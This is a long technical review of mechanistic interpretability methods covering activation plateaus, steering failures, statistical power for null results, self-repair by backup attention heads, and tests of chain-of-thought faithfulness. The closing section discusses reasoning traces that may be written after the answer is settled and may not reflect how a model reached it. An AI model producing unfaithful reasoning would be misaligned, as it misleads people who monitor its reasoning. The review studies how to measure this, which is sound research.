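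*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in such estimates to nonlinearity in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. It improves the estimate by adding a term for curvature. But on a perfectly flat stretch, the slope and curvature are both zero, so neither can reveal a jump further along. The paper's multi-step version calculates both at several points between A and B, so it is more likely to detect the jump.

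### Plateaus in the residual stream

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found flat regions of this kind in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 10-token passages and rotated the last token's early residual stream in random directions, keeping its length constant. The KL divergence from the original output barely rose until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no plateau when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution.

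KL divergence itself makes a model's response to small changes look flatter, because it grows with roughly the square of a small change in the logits. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.9, lowering that token's logit by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.0005. Lowering it by 1 produces about 0.06, over a hundred times as much. The comparison with artificial activations partly guards against this. Later studies mostly measured the distance between final-layer activations instead.

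In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another, in 50 steps. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. When two prompts differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the curve showing the change in output was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as movement within a single stable region. Because they scaled each curve to end at 1, a straight line can represent a very small change.

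They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. They disappeared when the MLP outputs were held constant throughout the interpolation, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves. This suggests that plateaus don't require normalisation, though that version started as an ordinary model and might have learned another way to do what normalisation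 did.

These experiments changed the whole residual stream at one position. A single attention head contributes only part of the stream, so ablating it may leave the stream on the same plateau. When an early ablation has no effect on the output, it makes sense to check the layers just after it. A change there that fades with depth suggests that later layers suppressed or compensated for it.

Newer models also have such regions. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 and found that real activations occupy separate *basins*, within which the layers bring nearby activations closer together. A barrier usually separated two real activations, and a small step there produced a large change several layers later. Artificial activations with the same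 mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one basin.

### Random directions and directions towards real activations

Many researchers use random changes as a baseline, so it matters whether a model responds to them as readily as to meaningful ones. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than towards an artificial one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same across 1,000 tests of each kind. On average, the output changed fastest after the activation had moved 20.6 towards a real activation or 26.2 towards an artificial one. A typical activation had a length of about 56.

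Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A step from A towards B adds some of B but also removes some of A, so they used the difference between two other activations as the direction instead. The gap between real and artificial activations then nearly disappeared when the artificial ones matched the real ones in mean and covariance. Completely random directions still had less effect. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the original result.

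Steps that removed part of A had more effect on average than steps of the same length that did not. A null result from adding a vector is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what was already there.

Some meaningful directions do seem to be special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they had to rotate an early activation before a late layer responded strongly. If only the size of a change matters, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions should need the same rotation as either direction alone.

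For random directions, the effect of a change depended roughly on its size alone. Mixtures of two concept directions had to be larger to have the same effect. An exponent summarises this difference. It is 2 if only size matters and rises without limit as the directions' thresholds become independent. The median was 2.30 for concept directions in Gemma-2-9B and about 2 for every control. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models tested. It might reflect error correction or some other kind of learned robustness.

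Differences in overall sensitivity were much larger. The most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. In another example, using 44 questions from the MMLU benchmark, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took a direction from a run in which the model failed and put it into a run that had not failed on the same question. This caused failure in 34.1% of cases, compared with about 1.1% for matched random directions. A researcher who tried only random directions could easily have concluded that the model was insensitive to changes there.

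### When steering fails

Steering with a fixed vector may stop short of the next basin or go past it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their vector was the average layer-16 activation on Chinese Wikipedia articles minus the average on English ones. They compared three ways of choosing the vector's strength on 10,000 tokens of general web text. Some outputs, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

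| Strength | Chinese next token | Next token in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Original difference | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best single strength on a separate tuning set | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen for each token to reach the next basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |

Steering at the original strength failed in many cases where a different strength would have worked. Choosing the strength for each token helped slightly more. Even when the researchers picked the best strength for each token after seeing the result, 3.9% of outputs were still in another language. Most of these were unfinished words, which no strength could turn into Chinese.

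The position of the intervention also matters. Researchers usually make a model refuse harmless requests by adding a fairly weak vector at every token. Finlayson and colleagues got a refusal from Llama 3 8B Instruct by making a stronger change at only the first token of its answer.

Steering in the wrong direction may fail at any strength. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes an idealised component that affects the output only through its sign. If the component is normally positive, adding to it never changes the output, but subtracting enough does. Researchers should therefore test both directions, at several strengths, before treating failed steering as evidence that a model doesn't use a representation.

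### Doses outside the natural range

Strengthening an intervention until it has an effect doesn't solve the problem, because almost any component can disrupt a model if its value is extreme enough. Some experiments multiply activations by up to 15, according to the same study. Combining values from real activations can also produce an unrealistic one. For example, suppose all real activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

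Ahmad and colleagues restrict their main claims to doses between the component's normal value and its value on the opposite prompt, because responses levelled off beyond that range. This is a sensible default. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that harmless changes can also move an activation far from its natural values, so distance from those values isn't a reliable warning sign. The comparison with an equally large random change, described earlier, is a more useful check.

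### A null result as a statistical claim

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on average, and that the change has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. With 25 prompts, the average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the average must be more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.39, from zero. An experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 17% of the time, and would otherwise give a null result for a head that matters.

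A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the standard rule that the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. With 25 prompts, that is 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the same power would take (2.8/0.2)² = 196 prompts.

More prompts make a missed effect less likely, but a non-significant result still doesn't show that an effect is negligible. Showing that requires an *equivalence test*. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before seeing the data, then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in the positive direction and, separately, in the negative direction. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive limits. *Claims,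 Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, contrasts this with the ordinary test against zero, which corresponds to the 95% interval.

Suppose that the smallest effect of interest is 0.1 and that the standard deviation is still 1. The table gives four possible results.

| Prompts | Estimated change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.10 | −0.49 to 0.29 | −0.43 to 0.23 | Unresolved |
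| 1,600 | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.01 | Too small to matter |
| 10,000 | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 to −0.01 | Real, but too small to matter |
| 1,600 | −0.20 | −0.25 to −0.15 | −0.24 to −0.16 | Large enough to matter |

Neither result in the top two rows is significant, but only one supports a claim that the effect is negligible. With 196 prompts, even an estimate of exactly zero would be inconclusive, because its 90% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.12. In the third row, the effect is significant but negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had over 11,000 paired trials, enough to make trivial effects significant, so it reports the tightest limit the data support.

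*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes the same distinction for a language model, Qwen3-4B. When the model answered freely, the data from 196 items ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 percentage points, the limit the researchers had set. The multiple-choice data, from fewer items, ruled out only effects larger than 15.2 points, so they called that result unresolved.

The choice of limit can decide the conclusion. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* used a limit of 0.10 percentage points, partly because repeated random controls varied by a similar amount. This limit was 30% of the average damage from ablating one block, and ablating one of the blocks did only 0.08 points of damage. For that block, an effect within the limit could still be as large as the block's whole contribution.

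A test's power also depends on how many of its cases are independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 195 probes to bound one effect within 0.4 standard deviations. The smallest effect the test could detect with that many probes was 0.335, but the probes came from only 75 prompts. If probes from the same prompt always gave the same result, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54, which is too large to support the bound.

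When there are too many components to test separately, Kramár and colleagues reverse the usual null hypothesis and assume that at least one component outside their list of the most important ones has an effect of size θ or more. They then patch random subsets of components and find the smallest θ for which they can reject this hypothesis. That θ is an upper bound on the effects they may have missed, but the method assumes that effects roughly add up. Redundancy can violate this assumption, as in the OR gate.

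### When accuracy stays the same

A large sample doesn't help if the measure can't detect the effect. Suppose a model answers four two-option questions, and ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 2 on each.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, normal | 5 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 75% correct |
| Logit difference, ablated | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 75% correct |
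| Log-probability, normal | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −1.31 | Average −0.35 |
| Log-probability, ablated | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −3.05 | Average −0.88 |

Accuracy doesn't change, although the component affects every answer. With a thousand similar questions, a researcher could measure this zero change very precisely and still miss the effect. Accuracy can also stay the same when answers do change, for example if an ablation makes 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct, so researchers should count changes in both directions.

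Log-probability has its own drawbacks. In the example, four-fifths of the fall comes from the question the model already got wrong. Log-probability also changes when a model becomes more or less confident without changing how it ranks the answers. In the MambaVision study, real ablations and shuffled controls differed by up to about 0.1 in log-probability but had nearly the same effect on the rank of the correct class. The study concluded that the difference was mainly in confidence.

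### What a positive control adds

A *positive control* is a case where the researcher already knows that the model uses the component. The researcher applies the same intervention and measure to this case to check whether the experiment can detect use at all. If the control also gives a null result, the cause may be a coding error, a dose that is too small, or an insensitive measure. The original null result is then little evidence that the model doesn't use the component.

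A control that works makes these explanations less likely. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used a similar check when comparing language models with different routers, the components that assign tokens to specialised subnetworks. All ten pairs of models in the main comparison were equivalent within a limit of 0.03 in loss. A model with another type of router differed from the best of these models by 0.033, with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041, so the measure could detect a difference close to the limit.

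A control is more informative when its effect is close to the smallest effect of interest, because an experiment that detects large effects can still miss small ones. In the earlier example with 25 prompts, an experiment would almost always detect a control component with an effect of 1.5, which is 7.5 standard errors, but would miss an effect of 0.2 in 83% of cases. A researcher can often create a control with a small effect by reducing the dose on a component with a graded response, then repeat the test on different samples of prompts to see how often it detects the effect.

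The control should also resemble the tested component in ways that affect detection, such as depth in the network. A late component that writes directly to the output is a poor control for an early one, because its effect passes through fewer layers that could reduce it. Even a well-matched control cannot rule out redundancy, since the tested component may have a backup that the control lacks.

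## Attention heads that other heads can replace

In 2019, groups led by Elena Voita and Paul Michel each showed that they could remove attention heads from machine-translation models with only a small loss of performance. Voita's group trained gates that switched heads off, while Michel's ranked heads by an importance score and removed the lowest-scoring ones. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues trace the idea that transformers may not use all their heads effectively back to this work.

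However, Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that some of the early pruning results may have occurred because other components made up for the pruned ones.

### A circuit with spare heads

The best-studied replaceable heads are in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task described earlier. The prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model has to predict "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model does this. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

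According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three *name-mover heads*, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (layers and heads are numbered from 0), then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two *negative name movers*, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names.

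Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its mean over prompts that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the information about who should receive the object. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

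When they measured every head's direct effect on the logits again, several heads had a larger effect than before. They picked the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit and named them *backup name movers*. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also changed. L10H7, which normally lowers the logit difference, now raised it slightly, and this change accounted for part of the recovery.

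Two of the eight backups, L9H0 and L9H7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Removing the name movers therefore can't change the outputs of these two heads. By the definitions used here, the two may be redundant with the name movers but can't compensate for them.

Backups are easy to miss when researchers test a circuit only on normal runs. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. They therefore added a test of *completeness*, which removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M and compares the resulting logit differences F:

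incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the three name movers, removing it from both should make the simpler circuit fail while the full model still does the task. The published 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when K was random or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst K, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model must have ways of doing the task that even this circuit leaves out.

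### How much of the lost effect returns

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They called this behaviour the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

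The study used 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the leading token's logit, with the total effect of ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output.

The later layers responded in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the leading token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. These responses resemble the compensated and cancelled networks described earlier. They were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

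Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has restored 60% of the loss.

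Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the ablated head, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct logit. For one head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, the direct effect on a token didn't predict the effect of ablation at all. An average effect near zero may therefore include some tokens on which ablation hurt and others on which it helped.

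Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if the model repairs much of the damage. The main risk is that a researcher may wrongly leave out borderline heads. Rushing and Nanda also measured only direct effects, so their results don't show how well a model replaces a head that mainly supplies information to other heads.

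### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair doesn't involve another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If no other component changes, the correct logit changes by

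Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 rather than −0.5. The difference of 0.29 is self-repair, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages cover only the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Across many layers of several models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the measurements are so noisy.

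Researchers can remove this effect by holding S at its normal value during the ablation. Using the logit difference also reduces it. If the two names' logits differ by 3, the same 2% amplification adds 0.06 to the difference, compared with 0.30 for the single logit.

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens.

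### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues looked for a systematic way to find backups. On their IOI prompts, GPT-2 small normally had a logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing them one at a time would have missed nearly half of the damage.

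Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, starts with a set S of components that the researcher already considers important. For every other component u, it compares two changes in the logits:

δ(u) = normal logits − logits without u

δ(u | S) = logits without S − logits without S and u

The score is

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

where E measures the size of a change. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability on the normal run, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. A positive score means that u matters more once S is gone, while a component that matters equally in both cases scores zero. Scoring the 141 heads outside S takes 284 passes over the prompts.

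Gong and colleagues justify removing S first by proving, as mentioned earlier, that measurements of single components can't always identify a backup. Their example can be written as a small network. Let q be 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are removed. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant component, both normally 1. The output is

y = q + (1 − q)b

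On a normal run, q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero. Removing b or n has no effect on y, and the gradient of y with respect to each is also zero. When q is 0, y equals b, so removing b lowers y from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

A second proof shows that the change in u's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u), equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of S. When S contains three name movers, each candidate u has three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way interaction with them. Conditional co-ablation measures the sum of these interactions without measuring each one, although interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

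Gong and colleagues checked whether their score ranked the documented backup heads above other heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
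| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Conditional co-ablation ranks the heads well, but its top candidates still include some heads other than the ones sought. Its average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these sets as S, the average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Controls like this matter because removing the wrong circuit can do nearly as much damage as removing the right one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found.

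The AUC of 0.941 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after the same removal. A method that closely follows that procedure reaches 0.971. A more independent test is to remove the name movers and freeze the suspected backups at their normal outputs, so that they can't respond. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads instead lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 (± 0.37) for eight random heads. Changes in these heads' outputs therefore account for much of the repair. Rescaling doesn't explain the ranking, since holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.

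The method predicts repair less well outside this circuit. Its scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests involving four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also depends on the choice of S, since researchers won't find a component's backup unless they suspect the component is important and remove it.

### Components that already oppose the signal

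Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating components are already active on normal runs, where they counteract the main signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, these components counteract it less, and researchers see the difference as compensation.

They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute. In each model, one or two neurons, called the *core*, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the core's activation to

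a(λ) = m + (λ/2)(a − a′)

where a is its normal value, a′ is its value on the partner statement, and m is the midpoint between them. The dose λ is 1 on a normal run and −1 when the core has its partner's value. At λ = 0, the core no longer distinguishes the two statements. (The dose α used in the previous section equals (1 − λ)/2.)

Setting the core to zero is a standard ablation, but where it falls on this scale can be arbitrary. Suppose the core is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so a(λ) = 4 + 2λ. Removing the signal means setting λ = 0, but setting the core to zero gives λ = −2, a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement itself produces (λ = −1). If the two values were 1 and −1, setting the core to zero would remove the signal exactly.

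At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with its value from the partner statement, run at the same dose, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They found that

contribution ≈ own + γλ

where own is what the component contributes apart from the core's signal and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*.

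For example, a neuron in Gemma had own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. According to the formula, it contributes −1.06 on a normal run, −0.33 at λ = 0 and 0.40 at λ = −1. Someone who compared only the first two values would record compensation of 0.73, although at λ = 0 the neuron still works against the correct answer, just less strongly.

The researchers tested 81 later components, and 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were *relays*, which pass on the core's signal. This ratio can't be generalised to the whole model, because the researchers chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity.

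They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Because the new values of λ lie between the fitted ones, these results show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight, and curves through the same three points predicted better.

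Ahmad and colleagues applied the same test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten heads in the circuit are late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the formula, all with negative γ. The strongest was L10H7, the negative name mover, with γ = −0.886, and the next strongest had γ = −0.127.

Of the other three heads, the backups L10H1 and L10H6 didn't measurably respond. The third, L11H10, had a curved response, apparently because the core affects it largely through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the core, the response became nearly straight.

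The test is small, and some of its results are fragile. If the normal run is left out of the fit, two of the heads that could respond no longer pass, and one that the swap can't reach passes. The larger models performed only one task, and the researchers measured a single answer token. The results are good evidence that proportional responses exist, but they don't show that all self-repair works this way.

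### Telling a switch from a counterweight

A single ablation can't decide between these explanations. Consider three invented heads whose contributions each rise by 1 when the main signal is removed:

| Later head | λ = 1.5 | λ = 1 (normal) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 (signal removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on when λ falls below 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Responds in proportion, but is at zero on normal runs | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
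| Always pushes back | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

An intermediate dose distinguishes the switch from the other two heads, but a straight-line response doesn't show that a head was opposing the signal before the ablation. The head in the middle row has own = 1 and γ = −1, so it fits Ahmad and colleagues' formula even though it contributes nothing on a normal run. Gong and colleagues' dormant backup behaves the same way if q can take values between 0 and 1. To show that a head was already opposing the signal, a researcher needs both the slope and the head's contribution on the normal run, own + γ.

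Ahmad and colleagues tested doses only up to 1, so another useful test would be to make the signal stronger than normal. A head that is switched off should remain at zero, while a head that responds in proportion should start to oppose the answer. A researcher could avoid unnatural activations by looking for ordinary prompts on which the name movers write unusually strongly.

The existing evidence suggests that the IOI heads don't all behave the same way. L10H7 lowers the correct name's logit on normal runs and does so less when the name movers' signal weakens, so it clearly counteracts the name movers all the time. The backups, as a group, already add 0.57 to the logit difference before anything is removed, so they are neither dormant nor lowering it overall. A negative γ is compatible with this, since the name movers' signal may reduce the backups' contribution while leaving it positive.

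Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as more name movers were removed, so the backups don't behave like a single sharp switch. L10H1 and L10H6 remain unexplained. These two backups might respond only when the name movers' output is missing altogether, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed which name the core was signalling.

### Heads that work only on some inputs

Removing some heads has little effect even though no other head replaces them, because they contribute almost nothing on the inputs being tested. Concluding that such a head has no role requires assuming that the test inputs include those on which the model would use it.

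A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Instead, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, called an *attention sink*, which carries little information. The vector that the head reads from this token is usually close to zero, so if the token receives 97% of the weight, the head's output is little more than 3% of what it reads elsewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as an adaptive way of doing nothing, since the same head can do useful work at another position.

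In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) first studied this in a one-layer transformer with a single head. Most tokens in its training data depended only on the token before them. But after any of three trigger tokens, the model had to copy the token that came before the trigger. The head was active at the triggers and dormant at the other 61 tokens in the vocabulary.

They then found a similar head, L16H25, in Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia text, it attended mostly to the sink, and zeroing it had almost no effect on the model's predictions. On computer code from GitHub, it attended to other tokens, and zeroing it made the predictions much worse. A researcher who tested this head only on Wikipedia could wrongly conclude that the model never uses it, even with a large sample and a sensitive measure.

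Sandoval-Segura and colleagues estimated how common inactive heads are in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They tried 12 ways of identifying these heads and zeroed the selected heads while the models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of inactivity was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Looking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of heads, partly because a head can also produce a small output by reading several near-zero vectors.

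The selected heads were all zeroed at once, so they weren't simply compensating for one another. But accuracy can miss smaller effects, and the set of selected heads differed for every input. The result therefore doesn't show that 12% of the heads can be deleted permanently.

A small output can also be informative. Suppose a head writes to the residual stream only when a name is repeated. On a prompt without repeats, its output is already zero, so zeroing it does nothing. But copying in its output from a prompt with a repeated name could make the model treat a name as repeated when it isn't. It is therefore worth measuring a head's output on varied text before testing it, so that the test includes inputs on which the output is large.

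### Whether an unused backup is idle

By the earlier definition, a backup that contributes only after a researcher removes the main component is idle if the range R contains only normal runs. McGrath and colleagues find such backups puzzling, because ablations never happen in normal use and protecting against them seems to waste parameters. They speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful during training.

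Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backups may also have a normal function. On their *iterative inference* hypothesis, each layer corrects errors that remain in the residual stream's current prediction. Several heads may be able to move a name, and the first to detect that a name needs moving moves it. In support of this, they observed the IOI backups moving names on more general text. The backups also started moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The hypothesis doesn't seem to cover every head, since the model doesn't appear to compensate for losing heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token.

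The IOI backups are therefore active in normal use, since they contribute a little on the IOI prompts and do similar work on other text. To show that another backup is idle in normal use, a researcher would have to test it on a wide range of inputs, including ones where the main component fails without any intervention.

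## Written reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is easier to edit than an attention head because it is ordinary text. When an edit doesn't change the answer, researchers usually conclude that the model wasn't using the edited text.

### Four ways to edit a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the best-known early tests, on a 175-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences, much shorter than those of current reasoning models. They edited the traces in four ways:

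- *Truncation.* They cut the trace off after a given sentence and asked for the answer immediately.
- *Adding a mistake.* A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model wrote the rest of the trace from there.
- *Paraphrasing.* A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued it.
- *Filler.* They replaced the whole trace with dots.

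For truncation and added mistakes, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original trace came before the edit. The scores below are the area above this curve, so a score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
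| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones nearly as often as it did the reverse.

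Paraphrasing the reasoning trace hardly affected accuracy. This null result shows only that the model doesn't need the exact wording, because a paraphrase keeps the content. Filler in place of the trace gave no improvement over answering directly, so the benefit of a trace doesn't seem to come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow.

When truncating the reasoning or adding a mistake to it leaves the answer unchanged, researchers usually interpret the reasoning as *post-hoc*, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was settled. Lanham and colleagues adopt this interpretation, but add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. They also had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

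### Why an answer can survive an edit

The model may have used the original sentence even if it gives the same answer after the edit. One reason is that the question often contains everything the model needs. On ARC Easy, the model answers 96% of questions correctly with no trace. The question and the trace can therefore be redundant, as two attention heads can be.

On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. But a more capable model also has more ways to reach the answer without the trace, so it should produce more null results even if it used its traces just as much.

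Some edits may also have been too weak to change the answer. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of the edits may not have been real mistakes. When a trace led to a number that was not among the options, the model often chose the nearest one. If the correct option is 7.2%, an error that changes the result to 7.3% will probably not affect the choice.

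In the mistake test, the model writes the rest of the trace itself, so it may also notice the mistake and correct it, for example by writing "wait, that's wrong" and going back. The answer then stays the same because the model read the altered sentence, but in this test an unchanged answer counts as evidence that it didn't.

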